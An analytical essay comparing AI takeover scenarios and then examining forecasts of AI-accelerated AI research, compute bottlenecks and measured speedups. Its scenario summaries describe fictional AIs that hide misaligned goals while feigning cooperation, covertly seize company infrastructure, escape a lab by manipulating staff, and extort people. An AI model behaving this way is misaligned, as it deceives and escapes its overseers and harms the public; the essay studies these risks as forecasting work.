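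Aschenbrenner thinks the project could go ahead without literal nationalisation. It could resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the labs agreeing more or less voluntarily to merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but also thinks it is the least bad option. He doubts that a private company could keep its models safe from Chinese intelligence, or that competing companies would slow down when they needed to.

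Aschenbrenner also worries about the power of whoever runs the lab. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he notes in a footnote that this wouldn't require employees' help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. Automating a lab therefore removes employees as a check on its leaders as well as on the AI. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he prefers it to relying on companies' promises.

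The government in *AI 2027* gets involved later and takes less control. The Oversight Committee's decision closely resembles one Aschenbrenner described the year before. In his example, the alignment tests are ambiguous, nobody really understands what is going on, and China has stolen the model's weights. Those in charge have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Aschenbrenner doesn't say what they choose.

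*Situational Awareness* treats loss of control as a serious risk but does not predict it. Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest danger from AI. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and dictatorships that could last for an extremely long time. He has also argued against a pause in AI development. He thinks the first stage of his plan has a reasonable chance of mostly working. He is more frightened of what comes after it, and complains, "We're counting way too much on luck here."

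### Two scenarios from inside the company

Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's, agreed that society was nowhere near ready for AGI but wanted to know what a large alignment failure would look like. *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (Ngo, 2024) describes one possible way that building a misaligned AGI could lead to humanity losing control, in a world where human-level AI already helps with a wide range of tasks across society. Ngo was concerned with "internal deployment", a company's use of an AI system for its own work, as at OpenBrain.

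Clymer's (2025) story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, published in February 2025, gives the automated company a larger role. Clymer is an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who used to work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, according to The Trajectory's podcast interview *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*. The story starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Their abilities improve faster and faster, and the company produces a far more powerful successor, U3, through a loop of self-improvement.

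U3 quickly automates the company's research and development. People worry about its alignment and about its internal thoughts, which nobody can understand. The company largely ignores these concerns because of intense commercial and international competition. Meanwhile, U3 has secretly developed misaligned goals but keeps acting cooperative. Once it is superintelligent, it covertly gains control of its creators' infrastructure, which makes the takeover in the title possible.

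Nearly all of this reappears in *AI 2027*, which came out two months later. *AI 2027* has scheming develop gradually over several models, whereas Clymer puts all of it into U3. In both stories, some people see the danger in time but fail to persuade others to slow down, because that would mean losing the race. Clymer's story, though, is a worst case and not a prediction.

### An AI that escapes

In Mukobi's story from December 2023, the AI leaves the lab. The story is a briefing at New Year 2025, in which a Dr Browning explains to the director of a week-old federal defence institute how the previous year went wrong. Unlike *AI 2027*, it names real companies and people, although the events are fictional.

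In January 2024, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind find a way to train language models to pursue almost any goal that can be expressed as a number to increase. The method uses a form of tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions and follows up the promising ones. OpenAI starts with products such as marketing and stock-trading agents, while DeepMind also applies the method to science. The models need more data, so Microsoft and Google bend their terms of service and collect YouTube videos, private emails and conversations from home speakers.

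Early in Mukobi's story, the safety researchers keep the models off the open internet and persuade the labs not to announce what they have found. In June, OpenAI sets out to automate AI research itself. Some staff try and fail to stop this, and many of the safety researchers resign. Their resignations lead the public to speculate about a powerful new technology inside the company. In July, hackers with Russian help steal the weights of an earlier model and documents explaining how it works. The material soon turns up on file-sharing sites, and many more groups join the race.

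DeepMind has automated about half of its AI research by August and more than 90 per cent by the end of the year. On 26 December it announces that its most advanced model escaped over the weekend by manipulating Google employees and exploiting unknown software flaws. The model is running without permission in at least seven of Google's datacentres, and possibly elsewhere. Hundreds of DeepMind employees sign a statement of regret that calls on other companies to pause. Within days, people are losing millions of dollars to scams, others are receiving threats ordering them to deliver raw materials, and someone is attacking public infrastructure. The story ends when the AI, which calls itself ALICE, phones the president on a supposedly secure line and makes demands.

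ALICE takes the risk that Agent-4 avoids. One reader of the story objected that a superintelligent AI would foresee that people might bomb datacentres or cut off the power, and so would cooperate until it could strike with overwhelming force. Browning gives some support to the opposite view, arguing that even a very intelligent AI needs time to acquire more chips, money and materials, so ALICE might want to trade with people for a while. But the same shortage is also a reason to stay inside the lab, as Agent-4 does.

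The story also leaves ALICE's goals largely unexplained. Safety researchers in the story fear that training models to maximise a number will bring back old problems with misaligned goals, but Browning admits not knowing all of ALICE's motives. Mukobi found the story useful for stretching his imagination, but did not think its one-year timetable was the most likely.

### Sable, a danger without an automated lab

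Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable has much of the same plot without automated research. Sable's company, Galvanic, sets it to work on a large collection of maths problems, and it reasons in raw numerical vectors instead of words. A global pandemic later comes in several waves. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists these among the details AI in Context changed for a 40-minute video of the story.

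Yudkowsky and Soares could easily have written a lab scenario. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become superintelligent immediately, and the story could have skipped from the opening of chapter 7 to chapter 9. Yudkowsky and Soares find this entirely plausible, but they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version in which Sable stays relatively unintelligent for as long as possible.

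This choice changes what the reader has to believe. The lab stories depend on AI research speeding up a great deal before the systems become too powerful to stop. Sable is dangerous without that speedup, so a company couldn't make itself safe just by keeping AI away from its research. But Sable has to gain power from outside, while Agent-5 can wait for people to give it power.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write", according to the website's list of questions on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. But Galvanic carries on despite warning signs, and in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they describe this as, in a sense, the point of no return. They use the story to support their wider case that every AI company should shut down.

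The table lists these works together with *AI 2027*.

| Work | Author | Year | Kind of text | Who runs the lab | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | Mukobi | 2023 | Short story | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | ALICE escapes from DeepMind and makes demands; the outcome is open |
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Argued essay | Private labs, then a project under government direction | Superintelligence by 2030; no prediction of a takeover |
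| *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* | Ngo | 2024 | Short scenario | An unnamed developer | Humanity loses control |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Clymer | 2025 | Worst-case story | The company that built U3 | U3 takes over |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and co-authors | 2025 | Forecast in story form | OpenBrain, later with a government committee | AI kills almost everyone, or humans keep control |
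| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Story within an argued book | Galvanic, without an automated lab driving the plot | Human extinction |

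## How fast does research go in the scenarios, and where do the numbers come from?

The speed of AI research determines how long people have between the first useful automated researchers and systems they can no longer control. In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027, when OpenBrain makes about a year's progress every week. The multipliers for the last two milestones in the table come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario.

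| Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 helps with research |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3, the superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most human staff have nothing useful to add |
| August 2027 | 25 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| September 2027 | 50 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | 250 | Superintelligent AI researcher |
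| December 2027 | 2,000 | Superintelligence |

Kokotajlo and Lifland place the superintelligent AI researcher milestone just before superintelligence. At this milestone, the AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the lab's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work.

Better algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, and computing power keeps growing at its normal pace in the story, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. A high multiplier also uses up the available improvements sooner. If the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year with human researchers, it would halve every 3.65 days at a multiplier of 100, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. The AIs would reach the limits within about five weeks, while people would have taken five to ten years.

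Situational Awareness describes a decade of progress in one year, which is a multiplier of about 10. At Aschenbrenner's trend rate, that much progress would make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient. In his more gradual version, the multiplier is 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 a year later, and 10 or more in 2028 or 2029. He thinks a year at about 10 would probably be enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027 and keeps accelerating.

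The dates in the short stories allow only a rough estimate of the research speed multiplier. Suppose, as Aschenbrenner does for superintelligence, that going from automated researchers to a system that can overpower people takes a decade of normal progress. In Mukobi's story, only about six months pass between the first attempt to automate research and the AI's escape, so the multiplier would have to average about 20. Clymer's takeover takes two years in all, which implies an average of at least 5. Halving the assumed decade would halve both numbers.

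### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out how long each step after the superhuman coder would take. They first estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, with a fixed number of researchers and no extra chips. They then divided that time by a multiplier that rises along the way.

The first step runs from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four possibilities:

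- The first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job, or very nearly (15 per cent). People would need no extra time.
- It lacks some research skills, and people have to build new training tasks to teach them (25 per cent). This would take about two years.
- The new training tasks also need far more computing power, so people have to find more efficient algorithms first (30 per cent). This would take about five years.
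- The gap is a scientific problem, such as learning from much less data (30 per cent). This would also take about five years.

They summarised these as a 15 per cent chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4, with an 80 per cent range of 1.5 to 10. For the multiplier they chose 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a constant 5 and about two months at a constant 25. If the multiplier instead rises exponentially as the work proceeds, the calendar time is

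T = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

where H is the human-only time and m₁ and m₂ are the two multipliers. With their figures,

T = 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years

or nearly five months. Their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. It is a little shorter because it includes the 15 per cent chance that the coder is already a full researcher. Starting from March 2027, this puts the superhuman AI researcher in July, a month earlier than in the story.

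The same formula comes close to their results for the later steps:

| Step | Human-only time | 80% range | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, or zero | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

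Human-only times grow so quickly because the calculation includes diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI ability rises by a fixed factor each time total research effort doubles. They count ten years of effort up to an AI that matches the lab's median researcher, and guess that another five would produce the superhuman AI researcher. Total effort therefore rises by half, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large, so total effort has to rise by half twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19 years. If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the next would take 60.

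These ranges are too wide to support predicting a particular month. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the story, and their 80 per cent range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whose combined median for the superhuman AI researcher was October 2027. The forecasters expected the next step to take a year, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation.

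### Where the multipliers come from

For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a lab in which coding goes about 100 times faster but experiments still take just as long to run. They guessed what the lab could do with almost free code:

- It could give all its chips to the most important project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times faster).
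- It could use smaller experiments where possible (1.2 to 2).
- It could catch bugs early and stop failing runs (1.2 to 2).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5).
- It might lose a little speed because all the coders are copies with the same blind spots (0.8 to 1).

Together these give about 5.8, which they lowered to 5. They stressed that 5 was just a guess. The story uses 4. None of the factors accounts for people stopping to review the work.

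Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating how much the superhuman AI researcher would speed up research. The first, a longer version of the same list, gave a speedup of 417 times, which they thought was too high. The second starts by supposing that everyone in the lab works 30 times faster, which leaves each person a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. They had asked six AI safety researchers how much having a tenth of their usual computing power would slow them down, and the median answer was to 60 per cent of normal speed. They lowered this to 40 per cent, because work at the leading labs needs more computing power, and calculated that a thirtieth would leave 22 per cent. (Their formula gives 26 per cent, but the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.) Thirty times 22 per cent is a speedup of about 7. They then multiplied this by 3 for having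 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the lab's best, and took some off because copies think alike, which gave 26.

The third method uses a survey that asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because the question covered all AI progress and not just algorithms, and multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gave 24.

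Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the last two methods agreed so closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5. It comes from asking eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there, instead of the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root of 6.25 because a real lab already has some excellent researchers.

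The higher multipliers depend on research taste. According to the same survey, a lab whose researchers all had the best person's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which raises the multiplier about tenfold, from 25 to 250. Nobody has observed a researcher at that level, so this figure extrapolates a pattern among people well beyond the human range.

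In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published the same month, replaced that forecast. The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it uses smaller speedups before that point. The revision therefore mainly affects the early part of the series, when AI helps with research but can't yet do all the coding.

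### How much progress does the extra labour bring?

Both works imagine an enormous workforce and a much smaller speedup, but the proportions are very different.

| Work and stage | Equivalent human labour | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million | 4 |
| *AI 2027*, September 2027 | 300,000 researchers at 50 times human speed, or 15 million | 50 |
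| Situational Awareness | About 100 million researchers | About 10 |

AI 2027 gets roughly 33 times as much speedup per researcher as Situational Awareness. Some of the difference may be because each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. Aschenbrenner also chose a cautious figure, describing a tenfold speedup from a million times more research effort as conservative, "if anything".

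In both works, the main limit is computing power for experiments. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments. More copies of Agent-3 can write and analyse experiments, but they have to share the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this shortage in the factor of 7 for faster researchers. They assume that better research taste can keep raising the value of each experiment, with room for at least a thousandfold improvement over the best humans.

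Aschenbrenner finds it hard to believe that 100 million excellent researchers couldn't use the same chips ten times as effectively. He expects the largest training clusters to grow so much that GPT-4-sized experiments will count as small, and automated researchers could run 100,000 of them in a year. His colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding careless bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Automated researchers could also learn to predict results without running the experiment, as senior researchers sometimes do for interns. Any efficiency gain would leave more computing power for further experiments.

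Aschenbrenner found an objection from his friend James Bradbury especially compelling. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside the labs do most of the work that advances the leading models. Bradbury's explanation was that academics lack computing power, a shortage that would also hold back automated researchers. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics had worked on the wrong problems, and that even those studying language models lacked the labs' accumulated knowledge. He also cited rumours that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but hadn't pulled far ahead. These replies weaken the comparison with academics, but they don't show that a lab could multiply its workforce a millionfold and still find useful work for everyone on the same chips.

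### Can labour replace experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes limited computing power as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The objection is that progress takes large experiments, so at some point a lab might be unable to go faster without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this into an economic model:

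dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side of the equation is the rate at which algorithms improve. A is their current quality, K is computing power for research, L is labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work at once. F combines computing power and labour into a single measure of research effort.

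The objection concerns F's elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling as labour grows. If labour and computing power both start at 1 and have equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula, a million times more labour raises research effort about 250,000-fold when σ is 2, a thousandfold when σ is 1, and not quite twofold when σ is 0.5.

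With σ below 1, an explosion on a fixed number of chips would require φ to be above 1. Each improvement would then make further progress so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would speed up without limit. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

A ceiling can still allow a large speedup, because its height also depends on how much weight computing power has in research. In the example with σ at 0.5, cutting that weight from 50 to 10 per cent raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. That is just high enough for Aschenbrenner's multiplier, but not for the 250 or 2,000 in Takeoff Forecast. To reach those speedups, the AIs would have to learn far more from each experiment, which would have the same effect as adding chips.

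Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as the relative prices changed. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

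They then measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the latest models it could run. Models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

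Which of these results is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the same company and year that puts 90 per cent of research and development computing power in experiments and 10 per cent in final training runs. The two figures may count different things, but the second would mean far more experiments.

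Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence against relying on small experiments. One group estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. If so, some of the progress that the scenarios extrapolate shows up only in large training runs. To learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

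Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI improvement as both getting more research work out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that still need a person. The second effect matters because a lab can't make up for an unfinished human task by doing more of the automated ones. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a fully automated lab would produce an intelligence explosion. In AI 2027, this bottleneck still partly limits OpenBrain in June 2027, when removing all its people would slow research by half.

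### Do ideas get harder to find?

Even with enough experiments, a lab could run out of easy improvements. Economists often measure this by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast research effort grows. If algorithms become twice as efficient each time total effort doubles, the return to research is 1. If they become four times as efficient, the return is 2. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, progress can keep accelerating when the return is above 1, provided nothing else limits it.

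In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years while a leading lab's research staff grew perhaps tenfold, which implies a return of 2. But he counts only people, and labs were also adding experimental computing power very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues include both. They put growth in algorithms, staff and experimental computing power at about threefold a year each, which gives a return of 1. An explosion on existing hardware would also have to continue without further growth in computing power.

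Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at a return of about 4 and report that Tom Davidson of Forethought had moved from 2 to 1.2. They think his method misses much of the benefit of better algorithms. It mainly measures how much less it costs to train a model of a given ability, while some new algorithms reach abilities that the old ones might never reach, however much a lab spends. They compare the old algorithms to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never play as well as the best computer programs even if he studied for billions of years. This is a good reason to think that cost savings understate progress, but the figure of 4 comes from their guess that people would need five years to get from a median AI researcher to a superhuman one.

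Cunningham and colleagues also asked how much AI would have to speed up AI research to keep progress from slowing. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a common scale. On their figures, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort would also have to rise 2.7-fold to keep progress from slowing, so each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on what AI engineers report about their own speedup. At that rate, the same improvement in algorithms raises research effort only about 1.8-fold, and progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips.

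This is evidence against an explosion being under way by September 2026, but the margin isn't large. With Aschenbrenner's return of 2, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, just below the estimate of 9. Cunningham and colleagues also mention an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold by a similar amount. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research could be lower and the threshold higher. They also found signs that the 9 per cent figure was rising, and didn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

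Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency. AI can at most double the code's speed. If AI improves some parts of training quickly but not others, the slower parts will eventually limit overall progress.

Aschenbrenner argues that a temporary surge could be enough. Going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million might improve algorithms 100,000-fold before diminishing returns took over. His conclusion therefore doesn't require a return above 1, as long as the new researchers can use the available chips efficiently enough.

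### How the forecasters answer the objection

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that smarter researchers can use computing power more efficiently, and he notes that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. This shows that research can get more out of each chip. But labs were also buying many more chips during those years, so it doesn't show how quickly algorithms would improve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

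In a fuller reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that experiments are a bottleneck but think that research taste can greatly relieve it. They cite as evidence the very high pay that AI companies offer their best researchers and the answers to their survey, which indicated a large gap between the best and median researchers even with the same computing power.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar argument against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about the limits of speeding up only part of a job. If AI can't speed up something that takes 10 per cent of research time, the rule seems to cap the multiplier at 10. They reply that AI can also change which experiments a lab runs. Even if AI did nothing to speed up coding and running experiments, which take half of the researchers' time, the lab could more than double its progress by choosing much better experiments.

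This is a sound answer to Amdahl's law, because progress depends on what a lab learns as well as on how many experiments it finishes. But it leaves open how far taste can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are very uncertain where the multiplier would level off, but that the story would go basically the same way if it stopped at 1,000.

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought expect a smaller explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they give about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of total progress, including the normal contribution from new chips. If algorithms supply half of that progress, Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress equals about five years on their scale, between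 the three-year and ten-year thresholds. If OpenBrain kept up its September 2027 pace, it would pass the ten-year threshold in about 20 weeks.

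## Has AI sped up AI research as the scenarios said?

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, which implies between 2 and 3 by autumn 2026. Through 2025, most measures advanced more slowly than in the story. The strongest evidence of a faster pace came in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, roughly matches the story's pace. But the estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind it.

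### The authors grade their own scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They gave each measure a pace, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. In July they added a note raising it to about 0.75 as more data came in.

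| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Speedup of AI research from AI | Already noticeable in 2025 | Behind |

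The last row matters most here. Lifland and Kokotajlo came to think that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the story. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for mid-2025, when the story opens, which put research speed roughly six months behind. The 65 per cent figure combines research speed with revenue, chips and test scores, so it is a better guide to the AI industry than to the automation of research. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping predictions by type, gave a mean of 75 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse indicator.

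The scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, roughly months 21 to 32 after its publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would fall in months 32 to 49, or about December 2027 to May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and adjusting for this moved their dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

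They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. In the story's 2025, AI personal assistants are unreliable and few people use them, while specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work. Both descriptions held up fairly well.

### The timelines model and its faulty graph

The dates in *AI 2027* drew more technical criticism in 2025. One of its supplements forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, partly by extrapolating METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given rate of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling every few months, and some versions of the forecast assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before.

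Critics objected that this assumption does most of the work. Suppose that the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. Then even infinitely many doublings take only

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10D

months. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it started at one minute or one hour. The present ability of AI models therefore has little effect on the date at which the curve shoots upwards. The acceleration has more, and researchers had only a few years of data from which to estimate it.

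A graph that the authors had circulated also contained an error, as Lifland and Kokotajlo later acknowledged. Its accelerating curve reached an 80 per cent time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, whereas METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grading, time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model itself. The lower figure is the fairer test of the public forecast, because readers in April 2025 saw the faulty curve, but the higher figure is more useful for judging the model.

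One author accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up. The team replaced the model in December 2025 and later conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that time horizon has "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts. It's unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

### The forecasts move later, then earlier

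Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was already 2028 when the story came out, and by August 2025 it had moved to the end of 2029. In 2026 it began moving earlier again. By then the team was forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", a system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

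| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came partly from data and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or around six months at his new rate, so it accounts for a good part of the shift.

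In August the team added a method that relies less on time horizons. It uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that would mark an automated coder at 20. The time remaining is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

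which gives May 2028. Lifland and colleagues combined this with extrapolations of time horizon and company revenue, and the methods gave similar dates. The individual forecasts still had enormous ranges. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and another 10 per cent that it would come after October 2070.

### Asking programmers how much faster they are

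Estimates of uplift often come from asking people how much AI helps them, and their answers tend to be too optimistic. METR ran one of the few proper experiments, assigning experienced open-source developers to do tasks with or without AI. It found that AI made them about 20 per cent slower, based on data from February to June 2025.

A follow-up study that began in August 2025 suggested a modest speedup, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, considered the result unreliable. Many developers would no longer take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing, which would make it look less useful than it was. Timing each task had also become difficult because some developers ran several AI agents at once.

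Surveys provide some evidence, but it is imperfect. In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May 2026, the median estimated change was 1.4 to 2 times for the value of respondents' work and 3 times for its speed. The difference makes sense because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. A lab whose staff think it is three times faster might be producing much less than three times as much useful research.

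Anthropic's own figures were higher. An internal survey in April 2026 gave an average coding uplift of about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed the number. Taken literally, it would mean that AI was as valuable to Anthropic as giving each employee four working hours for every actual hour, which Redwood considered very unlikely. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had used as evidence in a risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

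Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could get done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

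### METR looks inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids much of this difficulty because it starts from how quickly Anthropic's models improved. A small team spent 11 weeks on it, from mid-August to late October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models.

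The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. METR rounded this to about twice as fast and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Different ways of analysing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4.

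METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration in progress to AI's help with research, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

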